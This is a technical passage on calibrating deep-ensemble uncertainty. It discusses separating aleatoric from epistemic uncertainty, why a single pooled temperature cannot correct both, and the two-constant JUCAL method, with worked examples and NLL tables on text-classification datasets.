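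Wimmer and colleagues doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before a learner sees any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be as high as possible. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero for the sum to hold, however noisy the labels are.

The two estimates may also be strongly correlated on real data. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, including a deep ensemble on ImageNet. Input E has more disagreement than A but a lower mean entropy. Pairs like this must be rare when the correlation is near 0.999, so a method that treats A and E differently would have few such pairs to distinguish, though there would be many more at 0.8.

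### Errors that every member shares

A mistake that all the members make doesn't show up as disagreement. In the crop example, every linear model trained on enough fields gives 0.5, so disagreement is zero. The formula therefore counts all 0.693 as noise, although 0.368 of it is epistemic.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues turn this into an equation for losses. Part of a model's average NLL is irreducible, because even the true probabilities would incur it. The rest is reducible, and for a calibrated model they treat it as epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over members, it splits in two:

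members' mean loss − irreducible loss = (members' mean loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − irreducible loss).

The first bracket, which they call the spread, is the loss that pooling removes. It is visible because it exists only where members differ. Those differences don't reveal the second bracket, which includes errors the members share. The members' mean entropy contains both this shared error and the noise, so a user who reads it as aleatoric uncertainty will mistake some of the shared error for randomness in the data.

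Expressive networks can have this problem too. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, agree that a large network can in principle represent almost any function. But it learns from a finite dataset, usually with some regularisation (penalties or other constraints that favour simpler functions), and both can push every member towards the same wrong answer. They trained a deep ensemble to predict a number that, at one end of the range, followed a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the curve there, so the ensemble overestimated the noise, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were systematically wrong.

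The differences between members capture only part of the epistemic uncertainty. The members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same training set, so their spread reflects the random starting weights and the order of the examples, but not how the networks would change with a new training set. To measure this missing variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets from their simulation and trained ten networks on each. A ten-member ensemble varied less than all 200 networks together. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

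*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that a model's spread can't reflect its bias, but argues that the estimates can still be trusted locally if the spread is calibrated. An ordinary training run doesn't ensure this calibration, so it has to be checked.

Further training can even remove disagreement that was justified. Young tested a noisier version of the two-place problem, in which labels at the second place match a hidden value 90% of the time. The networks learned from many simulated versions of the problem, so the best prediction for each was 0.5. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, but disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight had correctly learned to predict 0.5. This setting differs from an ordinary deep ensemble, which trains on a single dataset, but it shows that members can agree because they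 all lack the same information.

### The visible share in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the epistemic uncertainty is visible in language models. They formed 72 ensembles of public models. Some contained copies trained from different random starts, while others paired similar-sized models from different releases, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. They also included their own small byte-level models in 35 combinations of size and training length. They tested the models on web text collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the public models' training data.

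Both parts of the reducible loss shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. The spread was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in one member and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. For the invisible part, γ was between 0.17 and 0.33. In the Delphi family the exponents were 0.200 and 0.326, so a tenfold increase in size would cut the spread by about 37% and the invisible part by about 53%. The spread therefore makes up a larger share of the reducible loss in larger models, even though their members disagree less.

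| Family | Members | Smallest size (parameters) | Visible share | Largest size (parameters) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 to 10 | 14 million | 8.1% | 405 million | 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 3 | 7 million | 5.3% | 1.28 billion | 11.8% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 3 | 191 million | 9.5% | 1.28 billion | 11.6% |
| Delphi | 3 | 447 million | 9.3% | 9.7 billion | 14.4% |

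These shares are corrected for the small number of members, yet the ensemble still misses at least 85% of the epistemic uncertainty in every row.

The shares depend on the irreducible loss, which can't be observed directly and has to be estimated. The table uses 0.334 nats per byte of text, near the top of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. At the bottom of that range, 0.260, the Delphi shares would be 7.6% and 8.7% instead of 9.3% and 14.4%. The visible share would still grow, but only slightly. The estimate doesn't affect the spread itself or γ.

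These percentages come from predicting the next piece of text, so they may not apply to the ensembles in earlier sections, which classify photographs. But any group of models can share an error, so part of the uncertainty can be invisible in those ensembles too.

### How training choices change disagreement

How much an ensemble's members disagree also depends on choices about training data that people make for other reasons. Heiss and colleagues point to conflicting advice. Some statisticians recommend a separate bootstrap sample (a random resample of the data) for each member, which makes the members differ more, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues preferred the full training set, which should make them more alike. In the experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, even bootstrap ensembles showed too little variation.

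According to Heiss and colleagues, too much regularisation usually makes a deep ensemble overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They report that batch size, learning rate and dropout also affect how much the members differ. People usually choose these settings without checking how much the members disagree.

The scale of the random starting weights matters too, and Young works out its effect exactly for a simple case. Take a linear model with more weights than training examples, and noiseless data. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that the examples constrain and leaves the others at their random starting values. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the members' predictions on a new input x is

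α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that lies in the unconstrained directions. Doubling α quadruples the variance, although the data and the fit to them are unchanged. If the true weights came from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ² ‖Px‖², so the ensemble is right only if α happens to equal τ. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and the typical error was 1.9%. Real networks aren't linear, and people often stop their training early, so the formula won't hold exactly for them.

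Attempts to save computation can remove much of the disagreement. A cheap way to build an ensemble is to train one network part of the way, copy it, and let each copy finish with the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their byte-level models. If s is the fraction of training that the copies share, the fraction of the spread lost, compared with fully separate runs, was about

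0.857 × s^0.445.

Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the spread among copies, sharing half removes 63%, and sharing nine tenths removes 82%. The spread was a further two to four times smaller among copies that finished by training only a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt language models with little compute.

They also tried to increase disagreement by adding a term to the training loss that rewards members for differing. The spread rose at every model size, but the individual members got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. Some of the new disagreement was error introduced by the training.

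The settings that determine how much an ensemble's members disagree also affect the members' entropies, but differently and sometimes in the opposite direction, as with regularisation. An ensemble can therefore overestimate the noise in its inputs while underestimating model uncertainty, and Heiss and colleagues see no reason to expect the two errors to match.

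## Why one temperature cannot correct the two kinds separately

An ensemble that overestimates noise and underestimates its own ignorance needs two corrections, and pool-then-calibrate supplies one. Heiss and colleagues object that the method implicitly assumes both kinds of uncertainty to be "equally miscalibrated". Their argument has three premises:

1. Averaging keeps p̄ and discards the members' disagreement.
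2. A single temperature applies the same correction to every input.
3. An ensemble's errors about noise and about its own ignorance can differ in size or even in direction.

If all of this is true, no single T can correct the predictions both where noise dominates and where ignorance dominates. The method's formula shows what averaging discards and what a temperature does. How often real ensembles get the two kinds of uncertainty wrong by different amounts is an empirical question, and there is less evidence on it.

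### What averaging discards

With thirty members and ten classes, an ensemble produces 300 probabilities for each input, but p̄ keeps only ten numbers, so very different sets of predictions can have the same average. Suppose an ensemble has three members and the classes are cat, dog and toad. Then p̄ is uniform if every member gives each class a probability of 1/3, and also if one member gives cat a probability of 1, another gives dog a probability of 1 and the third gives toad a probability of 1.

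Heiss and colleagues point out that these cases can call for different decisions about, for example, whether to collect more labels. A temperature leaves both predictions uniform, so it can't distinguish the cases.

Averaging usually preserves some information about disagreement, because it lowers confidence where members favour different classes. But inputs with the same p̄ can differ in how much the members disagree, and averaging discards that difference. The more closely an ensemble's estimates of noise and ignorance are correlated, the less information averaging loses.

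### The exact assumption

The words "equally miscalibrated" are hard to test because the two kinds of uncertainty have no agreed common scale. The method's formula leads to a sharper statement. Pool-then-calibrate is exactly right only if a single T satisfies

P(Y = k | p_1, …, p_M) = p̄_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p̄_j^(1/T)

for every class k and every set of member outputs that occurs. The left side is the true frequency of class k among inputs on which the members give exactly these outputs. The right side depends only on p̄ and T.

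For the equation to hold, the members' separate outputs, including their disagreement, must contain no information about the label beyond what p̄ contains. The true frequencies must also be proportional to a power of p̄, with the same exponent for every input. The earlier ensemble, whose confidence was 0.7 on half of its inputs and 0.9 on the rest and which was right 80% of the time on both, violates only the second condition. A more flexible curve applied to p̄ would correct its probabilities. But if disagreement does contain extra information about the label, no curve applied to p̄ can recover it.

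An ideal ensemble would satisfy the equation at T = 1. Its members would be a very large random sample of the plausible true probabilities, drawn in proportion to how well the evidence supports each one, so their average would be the correct prediction whether or not they agreed. Heiss and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian networks, which would be calibrated if we knew the right prior (the probabilities assigned to different weights before seeing data). In practice nobody knows this prior, and the members of a deep ensemble aren't an ideal sample, since their spread depends partly on training choices.

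### Two kinds of input with the same average

Inputs A and E from the previous section show what happens when the assumption fails. Both members give the first class a probability of 0.70 on input A. On input E, one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.45, which also average 0.70. Suppose A and E represent two equally common kinds of input, and the first class is correct for 80% of the A inputs and 60% of the E inputs.

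On A, the members overestimate the noise, because they give a probability of 0.30 to a class that occurs only 20% of the time. On E, their average is too confident. Since p̄ is the same for both, the loss is lowest when the scaled confidence equals the overall accuracy of 70%. The confidence is already 70% before scaling, so the fit returns T = 1.

| Inputs | True frequency | Prediction | Error | Cost (nats per example) |
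|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.026 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.023 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.024 |

When the ensemble predicts a probability of 0.7, the outcome occurs 70% of the time overall, but the prediction is off by 0.1 in each group. Because the two errors cancel, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition and its ECE is zero. The fitted temperature is 1, which leaves both errors uncorrected.

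The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Its average, 0.024, is the difference between the NLL of the predictions, 0.611, and the lowest possible NLL, 0.587. This average also measures the information about the label that the members' outputs contain but p̄ does not.

Changing the temperature improves one prediction only by making the other worse. T = 0.61 raises both predictions to 0.8, which is right for A but 0.2 too high for E. T = 2.09 lowers both to 0.6, which is right for E but 0.2 too low for A. Either choice roughly doubles the average excess log loss compared with T = 1. A more flexible correction wouldn't help, because any function of p̄ returns the same number for A and E, and the best single number is 0.7.

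Losing the distinction between A and E cases affects some decisions more than it affects the NLL. Suppose a hospital can accept a prediction or refer the case to a specialist, where a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs 0.3. Accepting the A cases and referring the E cases would cost an average of 0.25 per case. With only p̄, the hospital can't separate them, and it pays 0.30 per case whether it accepts everything or refers everything. Knowing which group each case belongs to would lower the NLL by 4% and the hospital's costs by a sixth.

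On real data, too, a pooled temperature barely affects ranking. Heiss and colleagues applied one to ensembles of fine-tuned language models on twelve text-classification datasets (six tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set). They measured how accuracy rises as a system rejects its least certain predictions, and how well the probabilities separate each class from the others. The temperature changed the average scores by no more than 0.0001, although small shifts are possible with three or more classes, as the earlier example of photographs A and B showed.

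### Scaling the members first

A shared member temperature is applied before averaging, so it can change the predictions for A and E by different amounts. In this example its best value is about 0.59. The prediction for A rises to 0.809, close to the true 0.80, but the prediction for E barely moves, from 0.700 to 0.704. The average excess loss falls by about half, to 0.012 nats, and nearly all of the remainder comes from E.

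E hardly changes because two effects of the temperature almost cancel. The members' log-odds on E are 2.94 and −0.20, so their mean is 1.37 and each lies 1.57 away from it. Dividing by 0.59 multiplies both the mean and the spread by about 1.7. The larger mean raises the averaged probability, while the larger spread moves it back towards 0.5, because the members' probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.5 and both become more extreme. Bringing E down to 0.6 while keeping A near 0.8 requires the spread to grow by a larger factor than the mean, which takes a second constant.

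"Equally miscalibrated" only roughly describes what pool-then-calibrate assumes. Suppose, in the same example, that all the members' log-odds are too small by a factor of 1.64, so that the mean and spread are wrong in equal proportion. The correct predictions would be 0.800 for A and 0.705 for E. Applying a temperature of 0.61 to every member would produce both, but pool-then-calibrate would still give A and E the same probability.

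Suppose instead that the true frequency is 0.8 for both. Pool-then-calibrate is exact at T = 0.61, but adjusting the members to reach 0.8 on both would require multiplying their mean log-odds by 1.64 and their spread by only 1.12. Equal errors, measured in this way, are neither necessary nor sufficient for pool-then-calibrate to be right. The objection as worded applies better to a shared member temperature. The stronger objection to pool-then-calibrate is that it ignores disagreement altogether.

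### The entropy split after scaling

Pooled scaling also breaks the usual division of an ensemble's entropy into a noise part and a disagreement part. That division gets the disagreement part by subtracting the members' mean entropy from the entropy of their average, p̄. It fails for the scaled prediction q because q is generally not the average of the members.

Suppose two members both give a class 0.7, and a fitted temperature raises the pooled prediction q to 0.8. The entropy of q is 0.500 nats, and the members' mean entropy is 0.611. Subtracting the mean entropy from the entropy of q gives an epistemic uncertainty of −0.11, but this quantity can't be negative. If the temperature instead lowers q to 0.6, the entropy of q is 0.673 and the subtraction gives +0.06, even though the members agree completely.

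One could instead measure disagreement by the members' mean divergence from q, which is never negative. In the first case, this is again nonzero (0.028) even though the members agree completely, and adding it to their mean entropy gives 0.639, whereas the entropy of q is 0.500.

A user who wants to report disagreement should therefore compute it from the unscaled members and p̄. She can show it beside q as a warning, but it doesn't change q and is no longer one of the terms that add up to q's entropy. A shared member temperature avoids this problem because the final prediction is the plain average of the scaled members, so its entropy divides exactly into the two kinds.

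### Do the two kinds really go wrong differently?

Heiss and colleagues describe over-regularised ensembles that would need opposite corrections for noise and for ignorance. Lowering the temperature makes such an ensemble overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and raising the temperature makes it underconfident where noise dominates.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a synthetic task that has one input variable and two classes. Where training data are plentiful, the members learn the class probabilities well but slightly overestimate the noise, so the ensemble is slightly underconfident. Far from the data, the members disagree more, but not enough, so the ensemble is overconfident. The example shows that the two errors can be in opposite directions, but we can't infer from a constructed task how often they are.

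#### Extrapolation far from the data

Far from the data, an ensemble can remain overconfident at any finite temperature. Suppose two linear classifiers give a class log-odds of x and 0.5x, where x measures how far an input lies from the decision boundary. At x = 10 their average probability is 0.9966, and at x = 20 it is 0.99998. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.945 and 0.995. Confidence still rises towards 1, even though the gap between the members' log-odds has doubled from 5 to 10. Heiss and colleagues note that a finite temperature can slow this rise but can't stop it. Many common networks have logits that keep growing far from the data, so they should behave similarly.

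Such confidence is sometimes justified. In another of their examples, the data cover temperatures up to 120 °C, and every electronic component hotter than 100 °C has failed. A component at 500 °C lies far outside the data, but it will almost certainly fail too. Distance from the training data is therefore an imperfect guide to the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

#### Overconfidence and distance

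Rahaman and Thiery measured how calibration on real images changes with distance from the training data. They trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with four strengths of mixup. They used a separate network, trained without labels, to map each image to a point on a sphere in 128 dimensions, and measured how far each test image's point was from the nearest training image's point.

Error rate, NLL and entropy all rose with distance. The ensembles were less confident about unfamiliar images, as they should be, but their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. This happened at every mixup strength, and the overconfidence was worst with weak mixup.

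We would expect this pattern from an ensemble that underestimates its epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't directly test pool-then-calibrate. For the scaled version of the plot, Rahaman and Thiery gave each member its own temperature, fitted on 50 images, before averaging, which almost removed the differences between mixup strengths. They didn't plot results for a pooled temperature against distance. A pooled temperature would probably leave some of the trend, since distance can affect its correction only through p̄. It need not preserve the trend exactly, though, because sharpening changes predictions by different amounts depending on how confident they already are.

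#### Unfamiliar classes

Another of Rahaman and Thiery's tests seems to favour pool-then-calibrate. They trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and gave it images from CIFAR-100 classes that look different from anything in CIFAR-10. They then compared the median entropy of its predictions on these images with the median on ordinary test images. The gap was 0.342 on average for a single network, 0.359 for the plain average and 0.521 for pool-then-calibrate. They describe the 45% increase over the plain average as a significant improvement in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

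A wider entropy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Suppose, in a task with two classes, that a typical familiar image has p̄ = 0.9 and a typical unfamiliar one has p̄ = 0.7. Their entropies are 0.325 and 0.611, so the gap is 0.286. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.845, the entropies fall to 0.066 and 0.432, and the gap widens to 0.366. But the order of the images by entropy stays the same, so a detector with an adjusted threshold would flag the same ones. With ten classes the order can change, which can make detection better or worse, and the difference between medians isn't enough to determine which.

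Because the fitted temperature was below 1, it made the ensemble more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar images, even though none of the ten classes was correct for the unfamiliar ones. Confidence rose more on the familiar images, so the gap in confidence between the two kinds widened.

#### A regression case

The same limitation is easier to see when an ensemble predicts a number. Mos, Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network with Mixture of Experts*, predicted the carbon content of soil from satellite images, climate records and terrain. Each of five networks gave a predicted value and a variance for the noise around it. The ensemble's total variance was

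σ²_total = σ²_aleatoric + σ²_epistemic,

where the aleatoric part is the average of the five noise variances and the epistemic part is the variance among the five predicted values.

They then multiplied the total standard deviation by one fitted number, T. This multiplies both variances by T², so their ratio can't change. T² corresponds to a classifier's temperature, because dividing the logarithm of a normal density by a temperature multiplies its variance by that temperature. A T of 0.92 is therefore equivalent to a temperature of about 0.85. For both T and the temperature, a value below 1 makes the predictions more confident.

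Mos and colleagues fitted T = 0.92 for their main ensemble and T = 0.83 for another trained with a different loss; both had been underconfident. Scaling reduced the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of their prediction intervals from 0.054 to 0.031 for the main ensemble and from 0.085 to 0.026 for the other. However, the main ensemble's NLL on the test data got slightly worse, rising from −0.194 to −0.183.

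If the scaled uncertainties were right across their whole range, the squared error divided by the predicted variance would average 1 for small and large predicted uncertainties alike. For the main ensemble, this ratio still varied with the predicted standard deviation (p = 0.0016). Changing T would not remove this pattern, because it would multiply every standard deviation by the same number. The other ensemble passed this check, but its ratio varied with the predicted carbon content (p = 0.0015).

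One scalar improved calibration on average but left errors in particular regions. Mos and colleagues attribute these errors to the networks' poor predictions of the noise variance. Their study doesn't show that an imbalance between noise and ignorance caused the errors, because they tested calibration against the total uncertainty and the predicted value, and didn't compare points that had the same total uncertainty but different shares of it from disagreement among the networks.

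The shares are also uncertain. Mos and colleagues report that disagreement makes up 48% of the main ensemble's variance in one analysis and 41% in another. The difference can't come from the temperature, which cancels out of the ratio.

### Reasons to keep a single temperature

#### One kind of uncertainty may dominate

If nearly all of the uncertainty comes from noise, a correction that suits noisy inputs will suit nearly all inputs. If E inputs make up 5% of the total instead of half, the fitted temperature is T ≈ 0.64 and the corrected prediction is 0.79 for both kinds. The average penalty falls from 0.024 to 0.005 nats, and the error on A inputs is only 0.01.

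The error on E, however, grows from 0.10 to 0.19, because E inputs are rare and the correction mainly fits the common ones. The corrected confidence also depends on the mixture of inputs in the calibration set. If E inputs later became half of the total, the ensemble's average confidence would still be 0.79, but its accuracy would be 70%. A pooled temperature is therefore safest when the inputs in use resemble the calibration set and mistakes on unusual inputs aren't especially serious.

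*The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (Bernard, Romero and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where noise may well dominate. Six teams built systems to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans taken after a heart attack. The organisers also scored each team's confidence in the volumes it measured, using the continuous ranked probability score. This is a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions, and lower is better. One team applied a temperature to its network's output. Four used ensembles of five to ten models and reported no temperature scaling. The remaining team had no method for estimating confidence.

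| Region | Temperature scaling | Four ensembles | No confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle | 0.002 | 0.011–0.014 | 0.012 |
| Heart muscle | 0.004 | 0.018–0.030 | 0.021 |
| Damaged tissue | 0.001 | 0.004–0.007 | 0.006 |

The ensembles did about as well as the team with no confidence method. Bernard and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty dominates the task, because the boundaries between tissues are ambiguous. They add that the ensembles' members had similar designs and trained on the same small, fairly uniform dataset, so the members disagreed too little to be informative.

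Both explanations are plausible, though the organisers didn't measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The results support calibrating the output and show that disagreement can be a weak signal. They are weaker evidence about pool-then-calibrate, because no team reported applying a temperature to an ensemble's average. The teams also used different networks and ways of turning their outputs into a distribution over volumes, so the temperature wasn't the only difference between them.

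#### One number needs little data

A single temperature is hard to overfit. Rahaman and Thiery also tried vector scaling and matrix scaling, which fit separate numbers for each class or for each pair of classes. Both methods overfitted the very small calibration sets and gave no significant advantage over a single temperature. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling has 110 numbers to fit, and the calibration set had only 50 images.

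This is a good argument against correcting each class separately, but a weaker one against adding one more constant. That constant would still have to be estimated from the data. If a calibration set contains 25 A inputs and 25 E inputs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.13. The true difference is 0.2, so chance could easily hide or exaggerate it. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the difference becomes fairly clear.

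Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration sets were rather large, with 5,000 to 112,000 examples in the text experiments, so the results don't show whether a second constant is worth fitting with 50 examples. With only a few dozen labelled examples, there may be enough data to fit only a single temperature.

#### Average scores may hardly suffer

For small errors, the increase in NLL grows with the square of the error in the probability. In the example with A and E, errors of 0.1 raise the NLL by 0.024 nats, and errors of 0.05 would raise it by only about 0.006. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore be noticeably off for both kinds of input and still get a good average score. Rahaman and Thiery found that pool-then-calibrate worked well on noisy images, but an average over all the images can't reveal errors that cancel.

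The results on text suggest that the loss from using one temperature varies a lot between datasets. Heiss and colleagues compared the pooled temperature with their two-constant method on ensembles built from 50 selections of fine-tuned models. On SetFit, a three-class task, the temperature changed the NLL only from 0.5310 to 0.5309, while the two constants lowered it to 0.4972. As with A and E, there was still something to correct even though the temperature had almost no effect. On DBpedia, which has fourteen classes, the NLL fell from 0.0331 with one temperature to 0.0288 with two constants, a reduction of 13%.

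On the reduced set of tweets, however, the single temperature and the two-constant method both scored 0.4979, and on the reduced set of film reviews the two-constant method was slightly worse, at 0.1257 against 0.1255. Its gains elsewhere don't all come from the second constant, because it also scales the members before averaging them.

### Checking calibration within bands of disagreement

A user can test whether disagreement matters for her own ensemble. She fits T as usual and computes the scaled predictions for labelled examples that the members haven't seen, preferably not those used to fit T. She then measures how much the unscaled members disagree on each example, groups the examples into a few bands by disagreement, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.

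With 100 examples each of A and E, both disagreement bands would have a confidence of 0.70, but accuracy would be about 0.80 in the low-disagreement band (standard error 0.04) and about 0.60 in the high-disagreement band (standard error 0.05). The difference between the bands would be clear, yet the overall reliability curve would show no error.

Inputs with high disagreement usually have lower confidence too, and a temperature can be wrong at low confidence for reasons unrelated to disagreement. The ensemble that predicted 0.7 and 0.9 had that problem. A better check therefore compares examples with similar scaled confidence but different disagreement, if there are enough of them. Rahaman and Thiery's plot is the same kind of check, but uses distance instead of disagreement.

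Confidence uses only the top class. For a check that uses the whole prediction, she can compute

log p̄_y − Σ_k q_k log p̄_k

for each example, where y is the true class, and average it within each band. Fitting T by the NLL makes this average zero over the whole calibration set but not within each band. It would be +0.085 for A and −0.085 for E. A positive value means that the band needs a lower temperature, and a negative value means that it needs a higher one.

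If the averages are close to zero in every band, disagreement adds little and one temperature is probably enough. If the ensemble is underconfident at low disagreement and overconfident at high disagreement, its members' spread is too narrow for the noise they predict. The reverse pattern suggests the spread is too wide. With only a few dozen examples per band, moderate differences could be due to chance.

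The check can't detect errors that all members share, like those of the linear models in the crop example. These fall into the low-disagreement band together with inputs that the ensemble models well, and they may cancel against other errors there. It also can't assess kinds of input missing from the labelled data, where an ensemble's ignorance is likely to matter most.

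## Correcting the two kinds with two constants

Heiss and colleagues propose Joint Uncertainty Calibration (JUCAL) in place of pool-then-calibrate. JUCAL adjusts the members before averaging them, using one constant for the size of their logits and a second for the distance between them. Heiss and colleagues posted it in February 2026 as a preliminary version of a project they plan to expand with more tests.

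### Scaling the mean and the spread

Let f_m be the logits of member m for one input, and let f̄ be their mean over the members. JUCAL has four steps:

1. Divide every member's logits by c1.
2. Multiply each member's distance from the mean of these scaled logits by c2.
3. Apply the softmax to each member's new logits.
4. Average the resulting probabilities.

In one line,

q = (1/M) Σ_m softmax( f̄ / c1 + (c2 / c1) · (f_m − f̄) ).

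The mean logits are multiplied by 1/c1 and the spread around them by c2/c1. Where the members agree, f_m − f̄ is zero and c2 has no effect, but it matters more the further apart they are. This is why Heiss and colleagues describe c1 as mainly calibrating aleatoric uncertainty and c2 as mainly calibrating epistemic uncertainty. A user who has only the members' probabilities can use their logarithms instead of logits, as with an ordinary temperature.

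Some values of the constants give methods from earlier sections.

| Constants | Result |
|---|---|
| c1 = 1, c2 = 1 | the plain average, p̄ |
| c2 = 1 | a shared member temperature of c1 |
| c2 = 0 | the geometric pool with a temperature of c1 |
| c1 = c2 | a rescaled mean, with the spread unchanged |

When c1 is 1, raising c2 from 0 to 1 changes the geometric pool into the linear pool. The best pair of constants must therefore do at least as well on the calibration set as both the best temperature shared by all members and the best temperature for the geometric pool.

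JUCAL has no such guarantee against pool-then-calibrate, which is generally not a special case of JUCAL. Inputs A and E from the previous sections both have an average of 0.70, and pool-then-calibrate at T = 0.61 raises both to 0.80. JUCAL can do the same with c1 = 0.61 and c2 = 0.685. But on another input, the two members give 0.999 and 0.401. Their average is also 0.70, so pool-then-calibrate still returns 0.80, while JUCAL with the same constants returns 0.89.

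### The solution for inputs A and E

The first class is correct for 80% of the A inputs and 60% of the E inputs, and JUCAL can match both frequencies. Both members give the first class a probability of 0.70 on the A inputs, so only c1 affects the prediction there. Raising the log-odds from 0.847 to 1.386, the log-odds of 0.80, requires a c1 of about 0.61.

On E the members' log-odds are 1.37 ± 1.57. Dividing by c1 gives 2.24 ± 2.57 and an average probability of 0.705, which is too high. Setting c2 to about 1.40 widens the spread, giving 2.24 ± 3.61. The members' probabilities become 0.997 and 0.203, which average 0.60.

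| | Input A | Input E | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.587 |
| Pool-then-calibrate, T = 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| Shared member temperature, T = 0.59 | 0.809 | 0.704 | 0.599 |
| JUCAL, c1 = 0.61 and c2 = 1.40 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.587 |

The fit is exact because the example has two kinds of input and JUCAL has two constants. Real data contain many combinations of confidence and disagreement, and two constants can only fit them approximately.

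#### Changes to the predicted class

Unlike pool-then-calibrate, JUCAL can change the top class of p̄, even when every member agrees on it. Suppose three members have log-odds of 5, 1 and 1 for a cat against a dog, so their probabilities for cat are 0.993, 0.731 and 0.731. The mean log-odds are 2.33. Setting c1 = 1 and c2 = 3 triples each member's distance from that mean, so the log-odds become 10.3, −1.67 and −1.67. The two moderate members now favor dog, and the average probability of a cat falls from 0.82 to 0.44. A user should therefore compare accuracy before and after fitting.

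#### Inputs far from the data

A large c2 can also keep confidence from approaching 1 as inputs move away from the training data, which no finite temperature can do. Take the two linear classifiers from the previous section, with log-odds of x and 0.5x. JUCAL with c1 = 1 turns these into (0.75 ± 0.25·c2)·x. For any c2 below 3, both coefficients are positive and confidence approaches 1 as x grows. At c2 = 4, the log-odds are 1.75x and −0.25x, and the average probability falls from 0.645 at x = 1 to 0.538 at x = 10 and 0.503 at x = 20.

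Whether that is an improvement depends on the input. The electronic component at 500 °C will almost certainly fail, but a c2 of this size could make the ensemble's prediction uncertain. Calibration examples usually resemble the training data, so JUCAL fits c2 mostly to disagreement on familiar inputs, then applies the same value to all other inputs.

### Fitting both constants

Heiss and colleagues minimise the NLL by trying pairs of constants on a coarse grid, then on a finer grid that extends 20% to either side of the best pair. The NLL isn't guaranteed to be convex in the two constants, because it isn't guaranteed to be convex even in a single temperature shared by all members. The coarse grid should therefore cover a wide range.

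The search needs every member's predictions and computes M softmaxes per example for each pair of constants, whereas pool-then-calibrate needs only p̄. Even so, the search took under 13 minutes on an ordinary processor with 50 members and 112,000 calibration examples, and about two seconds with five members and 5,000 examples. By comparison, training the models took 3,800 hours on graphics processors. Predictions for new inputs need no extra forward passes.

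### Tests on text classification

The main experiments use predictions that Arango and colleagues published for a large collection of fine-tuned language models, including versions of GPT2, BERT and T5. The models have 17 to 770 million parameters and classify encyclopedia articles (DBpedia), news (AG News), tweets, film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and pairs of sentences (SetFit). For the reduced version of each dataset, the models trained on a tenth of the examples.

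Heiss and colleagues built ensembles of 5 and 50 by greedy selection, which repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the plain average's NLL on the validation set. They then fitted the calibration constants on the same set and repeated the process for five random splits of the data. These are the mean NLLs:

| Dataset | 50 members, unscaled | 50, pool-then-calibrate | 50, JUCAL | 5, pool-then-calibrate | 5, JUCAL |
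|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, full | 0.0349 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 | 0.0348 | 0.0290 |
| News, full | 0.1541 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 | 0.1618 | 0.1479 |
| SST-2, full | 0.1137 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 | 0.1208 | 0.1143 |
| SetFit, full | 0.5310 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 | 0.5431 | 0.4965 |
| Tweets, full | 0.4763 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 | 0.5012 | 0.4772 |
| IMDB, full | 0.1050 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 | 0.1018 | 0.1005 |
| DBpedia, reduced | 0.0352 | 0.0346 | 0.0305 | 0.0341 | 0.0326 |
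| News, reduced | 0.1967 | 0.1964 | 0.1899 | 0.2050 | 0.1966 |
| SST-2, reduced | 0.1320 | 0.1320 | 0.1309 | 0.1472 | 0.1396 |
| SetFit, reduced | 0.3594 | 0.3594 | 0.3480 | 0.4051 | 0.3684 |
| Tweets, reduced | 0.4980 | 0.4979 | 0.4979 | 0.5294 | 0.5205 |
| IMDB, reduced | 0.1258 | 0.1255 | 0.1257 | 0.1314 | 0.1303 |

With five members, JUCAL had a lower NLL than pool-then-calibrate on all twelve datasets. With fifty, it was lower on ten, equal on one and slightly higher on one. Its advantage with fifty members was 1.6% to 13% on the full datasets. On the reduced datasets, it was 12% for DBpedia, about 3% for News and SetFit, and under 1% for the other three. The reduced datasets might be expected to show the larger gains, because models trained on less data should have more epistemic uncertainty to correct.

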